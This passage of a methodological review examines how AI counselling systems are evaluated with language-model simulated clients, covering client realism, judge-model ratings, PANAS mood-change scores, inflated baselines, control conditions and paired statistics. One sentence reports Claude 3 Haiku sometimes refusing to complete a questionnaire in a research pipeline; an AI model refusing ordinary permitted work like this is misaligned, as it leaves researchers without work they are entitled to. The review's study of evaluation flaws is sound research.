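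The extra 7 points may not be the same for every system, which would make the comparison between them unfair. A client that already scores near the top of the scale leaves little room for a better system to score higher. A client that accepts all advice also favours a system that gives advice immediately over one that asks questions first, though a real person might resist the early advice.

### Comparing simulated clients with people

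*Feel the Difference?* compares CACTUS dialogues with 58 real CBT sessions on anxiety, self-esteem or relationships. The researchers chose these sessions from 76 videos they had transcribed from public sites such as YouTube. They then drew ten samples of CACTUS dialogues, each with the same mix of problems as the real sessions. To trace the emotions in each conversation, they moved a ten-word window through the text and looked up its words in a lexicon that scores valence (pleasantness), arousal (intensity) and dominance (degree of control).

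Arousal varied far more in the real conversations, with an effect size of r = 0.84 for whole dialogues. The differences were weaker for clients alone. Real clients' arousal varied slightly more, but the difference was significant in only six of the ten samples. Synthetic clients' valence tended to vary more, but significantly in only one sample. Real clients made longer departures from their usual level of arousal in all ten samples (r = 0.34). The emotional paths of real and synthetic speakers were not very similar, but neither were those of different real speakers, so a low match with real sessions is, by itself, weak evidence that synthetic speakers are unrealistic.

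This comparison is only indirect evidence about simulated clients, because the CACTUS dialogues are scripts, not live test sessions. People who let others publish their therapy sessions may also not be typical clients. In addition, a word list can't distinguish "I'm happy" from "I'm not happy".

Hoang and colleagues tested live simulated clients. They combined two simulators, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, with each of seven language models and gave all 14 combinations profiles of people with depression. For comparison, they used the human conversations the profiles came from. They classified each client message by its emotional tone and by its stage of progress, from being stuck in a problem, to reflecting on it, to a clear change in feeling or understanding.

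Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40 per cent of the human messages were still at the problem stage. The simulated clients had mostly moved past that stage by about the third turn, and by the fourth their messages were quickly shifting from negative to positive. A counselling system would have sent only a few replies by then. If a judge model's mood ratings follow this pattern, even a mediocre system will appear to have helped.

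The simulated clients also wrote too much, averaging between 64 and 319 words per message, depending on the combination, compared with 18 for people. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people were emotionally neutral at any turn, but the simulated clients almost never were after their first message. The simulated clients also resembled one another more than the people did, and they all used a rich vocabulary. A test with hundreds of such clients may therefore cover a much narrower range of behaviour than a test with as many people.

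Patient-Ψ's conversations were closer to the human ones than Roleplay-doh's with six of the seven models, and almost equally close with the seventh. Larger models were not reliably better. The best combination of simulator and model used Llama 3.1 8B, and gpt-oss-20b beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b in both simulators. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so a newer one might do better, but greater general ability is evidently not enough to make a simulated client more like a human one.

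The human conversations in this study were crowdsourced or acted, so they show how people talk when they play or discuss depression in a research setting, and some patients may talk differently. To check the ranking, Hoang and colleagues showed 20 mental health professionals pairs of simulated conversations and asked which was more like a real patient. The majority choice matched the benchmark's order in 92 per cent of cases, but the pairs were all at least four places apart in the ranking, which made agreement easier. The professionals described the less convincing clients as too polished and self-reflective, and too quick to propose solutions.

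### How much better designs help

People who read or talk with simulated clients find several of the newer designs more realistic. For CARE-Bench, two psychology professionals talked with 50 clients, with and without the expert principles, and rated them from 1 to 7. The principles raised the rating for authenticity from 5.85 to 6.25, for resemblance to a typical case from 5.60 to 5.96, and for how much the client challenged the counsellor from 3.83 to 4.08. All three gains were statistically significant. The last matters most for over-cooperation, but that rating remained well below the other two.

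Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared a simulated client trained on Reddit conversations with three rival simulators, using 90 pairs of conversations for each rival. They judged the Reddit-trained client more natural in 69 to 80 per cent of pairs and more psychologically plausible in 62 to 71 per cent. However, all three students made the same choice in only 27 to 37 per cent of cases.

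In EmoHarbor, human judges preferred the full client to one with a simple profile in 64 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred it to a version without the Thinker, which suggests that both the longer profile and the private notes help.

PatientAct has the most detailed test. Sabour and colleagues ran 40 situations through their simulator and three others, using GPT-4o to play every client. Annotators with a background in psychology rated half of the conversations from 1 to 5. PatientAct scored 3.82 for the quality of its resistance, against 3.15 for the next best simulator, and 4.15 for realism, against 3.52. When the researchers made all the client's memories available regardless of trust, the score for pace of disclosure fell from 4.15 to 3.22. When they put the whole profile in the prompt, the resistance score fell to 2.78, even though the model still had the instructions for resisting.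 This supports the idea that a client is more convincing when the model isn't given what the client isn't ready to say.

A judge model would have led the researchers to a different conclusion about one part of the design. They tested a version of PatientAct that wrote its replies directly, without first choosing a reaction and a behaviour. Human raters thought it worse in every respect, while GPT-5.4 thought it better in every respect:

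| | Full version, human raters | Without reaction step, human raters | Full version, judge model | Without reaction step, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.37 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 4.42 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.75 | 4.42 | 4.75 |
| Quality of resistance | 3.82 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.45 |
| Emotional authenticity | 4.15 | 3.65 | 4.17 | 4.35 |
| Realism | 4.15 | 3.55 | 3.85 | 3.92 |

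Across the simulators, the judge model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.09 to 0.29 for coherence, disclosure and resistance, and at 0.33 to 0.37 for emotional authenticity and realism. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how high these correlations could be. Since GPT-4o had played the clients, Sabour and colleagues suggest that the judge may give higher ratings to text that resembles the usual style of its own model family. Judge models have done better at rating counsellors. In the Reddit study, correlations with human ratings of five support skills ranged from 0.54 to 0.79. A developer who uses a judge model to choose between simulated clients may therefore choose the less realistic one, even if the same judge rates counselling reasonably well.

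Whether a simulated client is realistic also depends on which people it is meant to resemble. Heo and colleagues found that the Reddit users in their data were plainer and briefer than clients in transcripts of spoken counselling, but disclosed more. A blunt client who swears may be realistic for an anonymous chatbot but not for a clinic. Making a client more resistant doesn't necessarily make it more realistic, because some people who seek support are cooperative.

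### Whether the ranking of systems changes

If cooperative clients raised every system's scores equally, researchers could still use them to find the best counselling system. Heo and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they tested the same seven systems with five kinds of simulated client. GPT-4o-mini scored each system from 1 to 5 on five support skills: identifying the problem, comforting, making suggestions, sharing experience and giving information. The table below averages the five skills for three of the clients. ESC-Judge prompts GPT-4o to play the client without extra training, and ESC-Role is a model fine-tuned on emotional-support conversations. The researchers describe both as cooperative.

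| Counselling system | ESC-Judge client | ESC-Role client | Reddit-trained client |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.07 | 3.74 | 3.09 |
| Llama 3, no extra training | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3 trained on Psych8k | 3.85 | 3.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 trained on ExTES | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3 trained on CounselChat | 3.72 | 3.79 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3 trained on ESConv | 3.35 | 3.64 | 2.37 |
| Llama 3 trained on PsyInsight | 3.19 | 3.59 | 2.23 |

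Every system scored lower with the Reddit-trained client than with the ESC-Judge client, by between 0.52 (the CounselChat model) and 0.98 (the ESConv model). GPT-5-mini fell from first place to fifth, with particularly large drops in its marks for suggestions and information. However, the top five systems scored so closely with the Reddit-trained client (3.09 to 3.31) that their exact order means little, and the two weakest systems stayed at the bottom with all three clients. Changing the client can therefore reorder the better systems, but large differences in quality still show.

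Cooperation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini also came fifth with the cooperative ESC-Role client. The simulators used different profiles, so the clients differed in their problems as well as their manner. The ranking also depends on the measure, since GPT-5-mini remained first with the Reddit-trained client, at 4.85, when GPT-4o-mini gave each conversation a single overall rating.

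A judge model might mark a counsellor down because the client is rude. To test this, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations. Their scores dropped more than the judge model's on four of the five skills. For suggestions, the students' scores were 1.58 points lower with the Reddit-trained clients than with the ESC-Judge clients, while the judge's were 1.07 points lower. The students had read the same rude replies and could have shared the bias, but the transcripts also show the systems failing in specific ways. They kept apologising to resistant clients and kept asking withdrawn ones questions. Counsellors can also play difficult clients themselves, as Yang, Li and colleagues arranged, but only for far fewer conversations.

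The mix of clients also affects scores. On CARE-Bench, counselling systems generally scored lower with clients who were low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness, or high in neuroticism. They also did worse with children under 12, partly because they used reasoning that young children couldn't follow. A benchmark with few such clients will produce higher average scores, and it may favour a system that does well only with articulate, willing adults.

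These results concern counselling skill, and mood scores need not behave the same way, but the CACTUS experiment gives a small indication that they can. Lee and colleagues found that their own model, CAMEL, reduced negative affect more than the Psych8k-trained model did when the client's attitude was positive or neutral. When the client's attitude was negative, CAMEL reduced negative affect the least of the three systems tested. CAMEL ranked first on positive affect with all three attitudes.

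## Who fills in the affect questionnaire, and what the answers measure

In CACTUS and most of the work that follows it, the "client" mood score comes from a separate judge model that estimates how the client felt. Other researchers have the simulated client fill in the questionnaire. Both procedures produce twenty ratings and a change score, so a results table may not show which one the researchers used.

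### In-role answers and judge ratings

In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, the simulated client stays in role to rate its own mood after each session. The paper describes these results as coming "entirely from the clients' perspective".

The judge ratings in CACTUS come from two prompts, which Lee and colleagues print in an appendix. The baseline prompt, used for the score before counselling, opens with "A person with the characteristics listed in the intake form received counseling". It then instructs GPT-4o to rate how strongly the person "might have experienced" each of the twenty feelings. This wording presents the counselling as already finished and doesn't specify which moment to rate. GPT-4o has only the intake form, so it probably rates the troubled person described there, but the wording doesn't require this. The prompt for the later score has the same opening,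 but it includes the conversation and specifies feelings "once the counseling session is complete". Both prompts require a short explanation before each number.

*DiaCBT* adapted these prompts, and Wang and colleagues reprinted them in *Steering the Compass* in 2026. The version in *CCD-CBT* replaces the intake form with a cognitive conceptualisation diagram and adds a sample answer. In that answer, "interested" gets a 2, with an explanation of why a person would feel only slightly interested. The sample appears in both the pre-session and post-session prompts, so it may pull both scores for this item towards 2.

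| | Judge model | Basis of the baseline | Basis of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (CACTUS) | GPT-4o | Intake form | Conversation |
| *CCD-CBT* | GPT-4o-mini | Diagram of the client's beliefs | Diagram and conversation |
| *MAGneT* | A judge model | Intake form | Intake form and conversation |
| *DMT-CBT* | GPT-5-Chat | Client profile | Conversation and client-state information |

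*PanicToCalm* (2025), on a chatbot for panic attacks, also subtracts a rating of the client's profile from a rating of the client's state after the session. *PsychEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI counsellors, lists PANAS under "client-level" evaluation, but a language model acting as a supervisor reads the transcripts and assigns the scores.

Having a simulated client fill in a questionnaire is similar to having a judge model fill it in. ClientCAST, the method in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on client simulation, has clients answer other questionnaires in role. For each question, the model receives the client's problem, reasons for seeking help and personality traits, along with the whole conversation. The judge in *MAGneT* receives much the same material. The main difference is whether the model answers as the client or about the client. The difference is larger when the simulated client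 has information that isn't in the transcript, such as the private notes kept by the clients in EmoHarbor, because the client's answers can draw on that information and the judge's can't.

### What a score measures when nobody has a mood

A person who rates "ashamed" a 4 may be hiding how they feel or may not have noticed it, but they have a real feeling that the answer can describe correctly or incorrectly. Dana is an invented client, whose shame exists only in a story. An in-role score is the model's prediction of how Dana would fill in the form, and a judge rating is the model's inference about how Dana feels, so neither is a self-report in the sense that PANAS assumes.

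Such scores can still be informative, just as a reader can tell whether a character in a novel has become more hopeful. But the two procedures are prone to different errors. Suppose Dana thanks the counsellor warmly while still dreading her parents' next call. If the judge's only evidence is her thanks, it will probably lower its rating for "afraid". A model answering as Dana might include the dread in its answers, but it might also make her as agreeable on the form as she was in the conversation.

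People who have an experience can also disagree with people who observe it. Wang and colleagues' ClientCAST paper cites research in which language models rated the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between client and counsellor, in real counselling sessions. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings more strongly than clients' ratings did with therapists'. A judge model can therefore agree with people as well as people agree with each other and still miss what clients report.

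Researchers could test the judge model directly on real sessions in which clients completed PANAS before and after. The judge would receive the same kind of intake form and transcript as in a simulated test, and the researchers would compare its predicted changes with those the clients reported. If the two matched, the judge's ratings of a simulated session would be evidence of how people might respond to such a conversation, provided that the simulated client behaved like those people.

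### How PANAS behaves in people

Watson and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to test whether people rate the ten words on each scale consistently. Alpha approaches 1 when the ratings rise and fall together. For feelings "right now", it was 0.89 for positive affect and 0.85 for negative affect, and it was similar for every other period. When 101 students repeated the questionnaire eight weeks later, the correlations between their two sets of scores were 0.54 (positive) and 0.45 (negative) for momentary mood, and 0.68 and 0.71 for feelings in general. Scores for momentary mood should change over eight weeks, and Watson and colleagues attribute the remaining stability to people's lasting dispositions.

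The period matters for the averages as well:

| Period rated | Positive affect, mean (SD) | Negative affect, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Right now | 29.7 (7.9) | 14.8 (5.4) |
| Today | 29.1 (8.3) | 16.3 (6.4) |
| Past few days | 33.3 (7.2) | 17.4 (6.2) |
| Past few weeks | 32.0 (7.0) | 19.5 (7.0) |
| Past year | 36.2 (6.3) | 22.1 (6.4) |
| In general | 35.0 (6.4) | 18.1 (5.9) |

Affect scores tend to be higher when people rate a longer period, because they have had more chances to feel each emotion. The CACTUS baseline prompt gives no time frame, which is a weakness because an intake form describes weeks or months of trouble. If the judge rates that whole period first and then only the moment after the session, negative affect could fall without any help from the counsellor. Average human scores for negative affect are 4.7 points lower for "right now" than for "past few weeks". Positive affect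 is also 2.3 points lower, so the missing time frame could explain some of a fall in negative affect but not a rise in positive affect.

The results from people may not hold for a model's answers. A model that rates the client as "better" overall could raise all the positive ratings and lower all the negative ones together. Cronbach's alpha would then be high, but only because one general impression determined every answer. The positive and negative scores would also be correlated, though in people they are nearly independent. Researchers could check for this by correlating the two scores across their simulated clients, and doing the same for the changes in those scores.

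Repeatability also needs its own test. Lee and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so a second run should give almost the same ratings for the same transcript. This doesn't show that a reworded prompt or a different judge model would also give almost the same ratings. *CCD-CBT* uses a second judge, Gemini-3-Flash, but only to rate three CBT skills, not the client's mood.

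### The validity argument in CACTUS

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that PANAS works with simulated clients. One is that clients with a positive attitude changed more than those with a negative attitude. This held in five of the six comparisons, all except negative affect with the counselling model trained on Psych8k. The pattern shows that the scores depend on something in the conversations. Cooperative clients may well benefit more, but the same pattern would appear if the judge gave better mood scores to clients who sounded agreeable.

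The other reason Lee and colleagues give is that the average scores align closely with human ones, but the match is not especially close. With CAMEL as the counsellor, simulated clients averaged 28.4 for positive affect and 22.5 for negative affect, compared with the means of 33.3 and 17.4 that Watson and colleagues found in people. The gaps are 4.9 and 5.1 points, or 0.68 and 0.82 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.8 standard deviations is a large difference.

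The human figures also come from a group of mostly students, who rated the past few days and had not just finished a counselling session. Other figures from the same 1988 paper give different answers, including those from a small sample of 61 psychiatric inpatients:

| Human group and period | Gap in positive affect (28.4 minus human mean) | Gap in negative affect (22.5 minus human mean) |
|---|---|---|
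| Mostly students, past few days | −0.68 SD | +0.82 SD |
| Mostly students, right now | −0.16 SD | +1.43 SD |
| Psychiatric inpatients, in general | −0.55 SD | −0.45 SD |

A score taken at the end of a session is most naturally compared with students' "right now" scores. The simulated clients' positive affect is close to the students', but their negative affect is far higher, which might be reasonable for people who needed counselling. It's hard to say which gap would count against the method without knowing how the simulated clients should feel.

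Validating the change scores requires evidence that the ratings change when a person's mood would change, and by about the right amount. Even a perfect match with the averages would not show this, because a judge that ignored the conversation and gave every client scores of 28.4 and 22.5 would reproduce those averages exactly.

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of psychological experts on counselling skill, not on mood. For general counselling skills, the Pearson correlation was 0.60, while the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.19. For CBT skills, the Spearman correlation was 0.65. They justify letting GPT-4o infer mood by drawing on earlier research into whether language models can work out what others think and feel.

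### Simulated patients who all have every symptom

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated patients' questionnaire answers with those of real people, item by item. The researchers tested 17 language models on eight questionnaires about depression, anxiety, trauma and other conditions. The main one was the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Each model played a patient with a severity specified in the prompt. The human data for the PHQ-9 came from 41,714 American adults.

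The researchers compared simulated and real respondents with the same total score. A total of 9 can mean one point for every symptom, or three points each for poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration and nothing for the rest. To measure how much such patterns vary, they took pairs of respondents with the same total and added up the differences between their answers:

D = average of |X₁ − X′₁| + |X₂ − X′₂| + … + |X₉ − X′₉|

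For the two patterns above, D is 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12, although the totals are identical.

Across the questionnaires, simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents with the same total scores. On the PHQ-9, at totals from 15 to 24, the models chose "not at all" for at most 4.5 per cent of answers, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for people. The models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99 per cent of responses. They did leave out symptoms that seem atypical of a condition. For example, on a questionnaire about physical symptoms, they reported fainting in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for people with the same totals.

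The researchers suggest that PHQ-9 totals are often too high because a model gives each item the level typical of the stated condition and severity. A "moderate" patient then has all nine depressive symptoms to a moderate degree. At two points each, these add up to 18, but the band for moderate depression is 10–14. The models' median totals were above the band for mild (12, band 5–9), moderate (17) and moderately severe depression (21, band 15–19), and within it only for severe depression (25, band 20–27).

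A model might interpret "mild depression" as a clinical diagnosis, which usually requires a total of at least 10. To test this, the researchers replaced the label with a description of mild effects on daily life. The two models' totals still exceeded the mild band in 94 to 98 per cent of responses.

People seem to be better than the models at imitating a patient without exaggerating, though this rests on one small study. In that earlier study of trauma symptoms, 39 students pretended to be injured to get a reduction in tuition fees. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For the models, the ratio was at most 0.37.

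There is also a limit on how much a short profile can do. Simulated patients can differ only because their profiles contain different information or because the model's individual answers are random. The researchers express this as an inequality:

H(answers) ≤ I(profile; answers) + sum of H(each answer | profile)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is the amount of information from the profile that reaches the answers. A prompt that names one of four severities supplies at most 2 bits. The researchers tried 400 CACTUS intake forms, which could supply up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. But only 43 to 68 per cent of the clients' answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 per cent for people with the same total scores.

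Several remedies helped without solving the problem. These are medians for seven models on the PHQ-9:

| Prompt | Variation, as a percentage of that among real respondents |
|---|---|
| Severity only | 16 |
| Severity and a biography | 23 |
| Severity and a reminder that people differ | 29 |
| Target total instead of severity | 35 |
| CACTUS intake form | 39 |
| CACTUS intake form with the client's negative thought and thinking pattern | 37 |
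| Five answer sheets from real people | 48 |

Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably close the gap, and none of the 52 configurations exceeded 57 per cent. The best results came from interviews in which the model received a real person's symptom profile and only had to put it into words. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in the profiles.

In those interviews, when a patient's profile listed a symptom on "several days", the model that rated the transcript gave it a higher frequency in 91 per cent of cases. Human raters did so in 75 per cent. Much of the exaggeration was therefore in the patient's words, but the model judge seems to have added to it.

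The study didn't use PANAS, so applying its findings to mood scores is an inference, though it seems reasonable because nothing in the proposed explanation is specific to symptoms. A simulated client might get a 3 or 4 on almost every negative word, whereas a real person could be deeply ashamed and not at all hostile. Or a model might treat "hostile" as untypical of a sad client, as happened with fainting, and rate it too low. Testing this would require item-by-item PANAS answers from people in comparable situations.

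### How a high baseline becomes an improvement

An exaggerated baseline can make counselling look effective even when it does nothing. The measured change is the true change plus the difference between two errors:

measured change = true change + (error after − error before)

In Dana's example, the judge scored her negative affect at 33 before the session and 23 after it. Suppose fair scores would have been 27 and 23. The judge would then have reported a fall of 10 points instead of 4. If it had scored her 6 points too high both times, the reported fall would still have been 4.

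The exaggeration is probably greater in the baseline score than in the later one, so the two may not cancel. The baseline comes from a document that is mostly a list of problems, while the later score comes at least partly from a conversation in which the client has been talking politely with someone helpful. A high baseline also leaves more room for improvement. Because the minimum score is 10, Dana can fall 23 points from 33 but only 17 from 27.

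Published baselines are high enough to make this a practical concern. The simulated clients in *Steering the Compass* began with a mean negative affect of 3.49 per item, equivalent to a total of 34.9, whereas Watson and colleagues' psychiatric inpatients averaged 26.6 (SD 9.2). The simulated clients' positive affect, at 20.4, was 12 points below the inpatients' average. The inpatients rated how they felt in general, and a person about to discuss a painful problem may feel worse than that. Still, the simulated clients were supposedly seeking ordinary counselling, and their scores indicated more distress than the inpatients' did.

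Comparing affect scores from before and after a conversation would be fairer if the same rater gave both, using the same prompt and the same kind of material, and if the questionnaire asked about "right now" each time. For example, a judge could rate the client's first few messages and then the last few.

### Asking the client about the session

ClientCAST gives the simulated client five questionnaires that psychologists use with real clients, but only after the conversation, so there is no baseline. Some items concern the outcome, such as whether the client now has a clearer idea of how to change. Others concern the alliance, such as whether the counsellor seemed respectful. The Session Evaluation Questionnaire covers feelings, using pairs of opposites such as "happy" and "sad" to give scores for depth, smoothness, positivity and arousal. Several items allow for a bad result, including one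 on whether counselling hurt the client in some way.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on transcripts of 300 counselling sessions between people, 213 of high quality and 87 of low quality according to the principles of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change. A language model extracted a profile of each client, then answered the questionnaires as that client, based on the original session. The outcome and alliance scores clearly separated high-quality sessions from low-quality ones, especially when Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 3 70B played the client, but the positivity and arousal scores did not.

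This matters for PANAS because positivity is the ClientCAST score closest to mood. Wang and colleagues argue that the result reflects how therapy works, since a session that explores a painful subject can be both useful and unpleasant. If so, a system that makes the client feel better immediately isn't necessarily the better counsellor. The test is limited, though, because it used scores from after the session rather than changes in scores, and because outside raters, not the clients, assigned the quality labels.

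To test stability, Wang and colleagues also had language models re-create each session in a new conversation, with one model imitating the original therapist, and compared the two versions' scores. With Llama 3 70B, the correlations were 0.95 for outcome and alliance and 0.91 for positivity, but 0.54 for arousal. With Claude 3 Haiku, the correlations for positivity and arousal fell to 0.72 and 0.23. Many PANAS words, such as "excited", "active" and "jittery", describe high arousal, so their ratings could be similarly unstable, but nobody can tell from these questionnaires alone.

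Claude 3 Haiku sometimes refused to complete a questionnaire, and Mixtral 8×7B occasionally gave a rating outside the permitted range. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but evaluators still have to decide how to handle missing answers and out-of-range ratings.

### Scoring emotion throughout the conversation

A before-and-after score also misses changes in emotion during the conversation. In *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) score the client's emotion after every exchange. GPT-4o plays a distressed user for 40 turns after the opening exchange, and the researchers introduce up to three setbacks during those turns. For example, a user who regrets their life choices might attend a family gathering where relatives compare them with more successful people. A separate model then rates the sentiment of each turn from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

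The simplest result is the average score over all turns, which Tan and colleagues call the baseline emotional level, although it isn't a score from before the session. Suppose Dana's scores over five turns are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 with one system, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 with another. Both sets of scores rise by 0.5 from the first turn to the last, but the averages are 0.46 and 0.30 because Dana felt bad for most of the conversation with the second system.

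Another measure, emotional trajectory volatility, compares upward and downward moves. The researchers divide the emotional scale into levels e₁, e₂ and so on, from worst to best, and calculate:

ETV = sum over all pairs i < j of ω(eᵢ) × (eⱼ − eᵢ) × (mᵢⱼ − mⱼᵢ)

Here mᵢⱼ is the probability that a client at level i will be at level j after the next exchange. If clients move from "low" to "neutral" half the time and slip back a fifth of the time, that pair contributes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 times the distance between the levels, times a weight ω that is larger for improvement from the lowest levels. Despite the name, a higher score is better.

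A system can rank differently on the two measures. Of 18 models tested in English, DeepSeek-R1 came third on average emotion but ninth on ETV. The Chinese model Kimi-K2 came first on both. Researchers studying whether support remains effective after bad news would learn more from these measures than from a single change score.

Trajectory scoring also uses the same rater on the same kind of text at every point, so it avoids comparing a profile with a conversation. But it measures the tone of what the client writes, and a polite client can write cheerfully while still upset. To check the sentiment ratings, Tan and colleagues had three experts label the turns in nearly 2,000 dialogues as positive or negative. The ratings matched about 90 per cent of the labels in English and 75 per cent in Chinese. With that many mismatches in Chinese, some of the apparent movement in a trajectory may come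 from rater error. The check also used everyday conversations rather than counselling sessions, where a client can sound negative because they have begun to talk about what is wrong.

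## Control conditions and statistical comparison

A simulated client's mood score can improve for reasons unrelated to counselling. The model simulating the client may answer differently when the questionnaire is repeated, or after any long conversation, or because it has learned to associate seeing a counsellor with feeling better. Researchers use control conditions to separate these effects from the effect of the counselling.

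### What each comparison isolates

Trials with people need controls for other reasons: natural recovery, the patient's expectation of getting better, and regression to the mean. People tend to seek help when their symptoms are unusually bad, so the next measurement is often better even without treatment. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials with 2,900 patients. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with an active treatment.

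Some of this improvement comes before treatment starts. *Not just spontaneous remission* (Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,744 patients of a Swedish internet clinic from their first questionnaire to the start of treatment. They improved on average, but the length of the wait only weakly predicted the improvement. This suggests causes that act quickly, such as regression to the mean or a reaction to the assessment.

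Controls in a study with simulated clients need to account for the effects of the procedure and the model, but not for natural recovery, because no weeks pass in which a client could improve. They also need to account for regression to the mean, which can occur if researchers select clients by a noisy score, for instance by keeping only the profiles that a judge model rates above 30 for negative affect.

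| Comparison | What the difference in scores reflects |
|---|---|
| System against no session | Everything about having a conversation |
| System against neutral chat of equal length | The counselling, beyond a polite conversation |
| System against a plain general-purpose model | The system's special training or prompts, if both use the same underlying model |
| System against itself with one part removed | That part |
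| System against a rival system | Everything that differs between the two |

In the no-session control, researchers collect the baseline and second scores with no conversation in between. Any change must come from repeating the question or from different wording in the second prompt. In a useful variation, they tell the judge model that the client has completed a counselling session but give it no transcript. If the score improves, the improvement reflects the model's tendency to associate counselling with better scores.

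Neutral chat also controls for the length of the conversation, which can change scores even without counselling. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), five models played patients with eating disorders and talked for nine exchanges with a scripted partner, who asked simple questions, offered no opinions and did not try to treat them. Between the third exchange and the ninth, the patients' own scores on an eating-disorder questionnaire got worse with four of the five models. The changes were small but statistically significant, from 0.08 to 0.22 on a scale of 0 to 6. Mood scores might drift in the other direction, so researchers have to measure the drift with their own client model and questionnaire.

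A neutral conversation partner is hard to design. If it talks about the weather, a client who came to discuss a job loss may complain or keep returning to the job loss. But a partner that listens attentively while the client talks about the job loss is already offering a kind of support. Sabour and colleagues used a listening partner to test their simulated clients, a therapist model that talked for 15 turns under instructions not to teach techniques or push for a resolution. Such a control is hard to outperform. *The Other Side of the Coin*, a review of negative expectations in psychotherapy, cites studies in which therapy did only slightly better than non-directive support.

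The same review notes that the measured advantage of a therapy depends strongly on how closely the control matches it in structure. A five-turn chat is therefore a poor control for a 35-turn session. *Reframe Your Life Story* (2025), on a narrative-therapy system, had each of 260 simulated clients talk with every system for at least 35 turns. This minimum prevents very short sessions, but one system can still talk much longer than another, so researchers should also set a maximum or report word counts.

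Comparing a counselling system with a plain model is informative only if they differ in little besides the method. In the mood test in *Steering the Compass*, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a smaller model trained to choose CBT strategies, so both the model and the method differed. Their test of single replies isolated the method better, because each model wrote replies with and without a chosen strategy. The replies with a strategy were closer to the reference replies, but this test measured text similarity, not a client's mood.

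Ablation, which means removing one part of a system, shows most specifically what that part contributes. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) used one base model and the same patient profiles across 900 simulated sessions to separate the effects of two training methods and of reasoning before each reply. A judge model scored the therapist's empathy and adherence to the therapy, but the same design would also work with a mood questionnaire.

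### From raw change to net change

Subtracting the control condition's change score from the system's gives the net change:

net change = (after − before) with the system − (after − before) in the control condition

Suppose a set of clients starts with an average negative affect of 32, on a scale from 10 to 50, and goes through four conditions.

| Condition | Before | After | Raw change | Net of no session | Net of neutral chat |
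|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 32 | 22 | −10 | −8 | −2 |
| System B | 32 | 21 | −11 | −9 | −3 |
| Neutral chat | 32 | 24 | −8 | −6 | – |
| No session | 32 | 30 | −2 | – | – |

Of System A's 10-point fall, two points come from repeating the questionnaire, six from having a polite conversation, and two from whatever A adds to that. The comparison with neutral chat therefore supports a much weaker claim than the raw changes do, although B's advantage over A is one point whether or not the neutral-chat change is subtracted.

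Which control to subtract depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether the counselling method adds anything needs the neutral-chat control. Someone deciding whether a lonely person should have a chatbot at all might care more about the comparison with no session, because company could be part of the benefit. With simulated clients, though, subtraction can't show whether the six points from polite conversation reflect comfort that a person would also feel or just a tendency of the model playing the client.

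Subtraction also assumes that the unwanted effects are equally large in both conditions. They may differ if the judge model's prompt calls one transcript "counselling" and the other "a chat", since the word "counselling" may lead the judge to score more improvement. Researchers can prevent this by using the same scoring prompt for both. The assumption also fails if neutral chat already brings many clients close to the minimum score of 10.

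Testing each condition against its own baseline, then reporting that clients improved significantly with the system but not in the control, can be badly misleading, as Bland and Altman (2011) show in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*. They simulated trials with two groups of 30 people who received equally effective treatments, and both groups improved by half a standard deviation on average. In 37.1 per cent of 10,000 trials, one group's improvement was statistically significant and the other's wasn't. If each group has a probability P of reaching significance, the probability of this split result is 2P(1 − P), which can be as high as 50 per cent. With three groups it can reach 75 per cent. Comparing the groups directly wrongly found a difference in only about 5 per cent of trials, as expected.

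Simulated clients usually improve so much that every system's change from baseline can be significant, even that of neutral chat. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that every system works. Directly testing the net change, which is a system's change minus neutral chat's, avoids this mistake.

### Comparing system A with system B

Because each simulated client can talk with both systems, researchers can calculate a difference for every client and analyse those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis whenever two models face the same test items. For client i:

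dᵢ = score after B − score after A

standard error = SD of the differences ÷ √(number of clients)

95% interval = average difference ± t × standard error

The multiplier t is close to 1.96 for large samples and higher for small ones. In the example, the average difference is 21 − 22 = −1. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error with 20 clients is 4 ÷ √20 = 0.89 and t is 2.09, so the interval runs from about −2.9 to +0.9. B could be almost three points better than A or almost one point worse. With 450 clients, the standard error falls to 0.19 and the interval runs from −1.4 to −0.6, which favours B.

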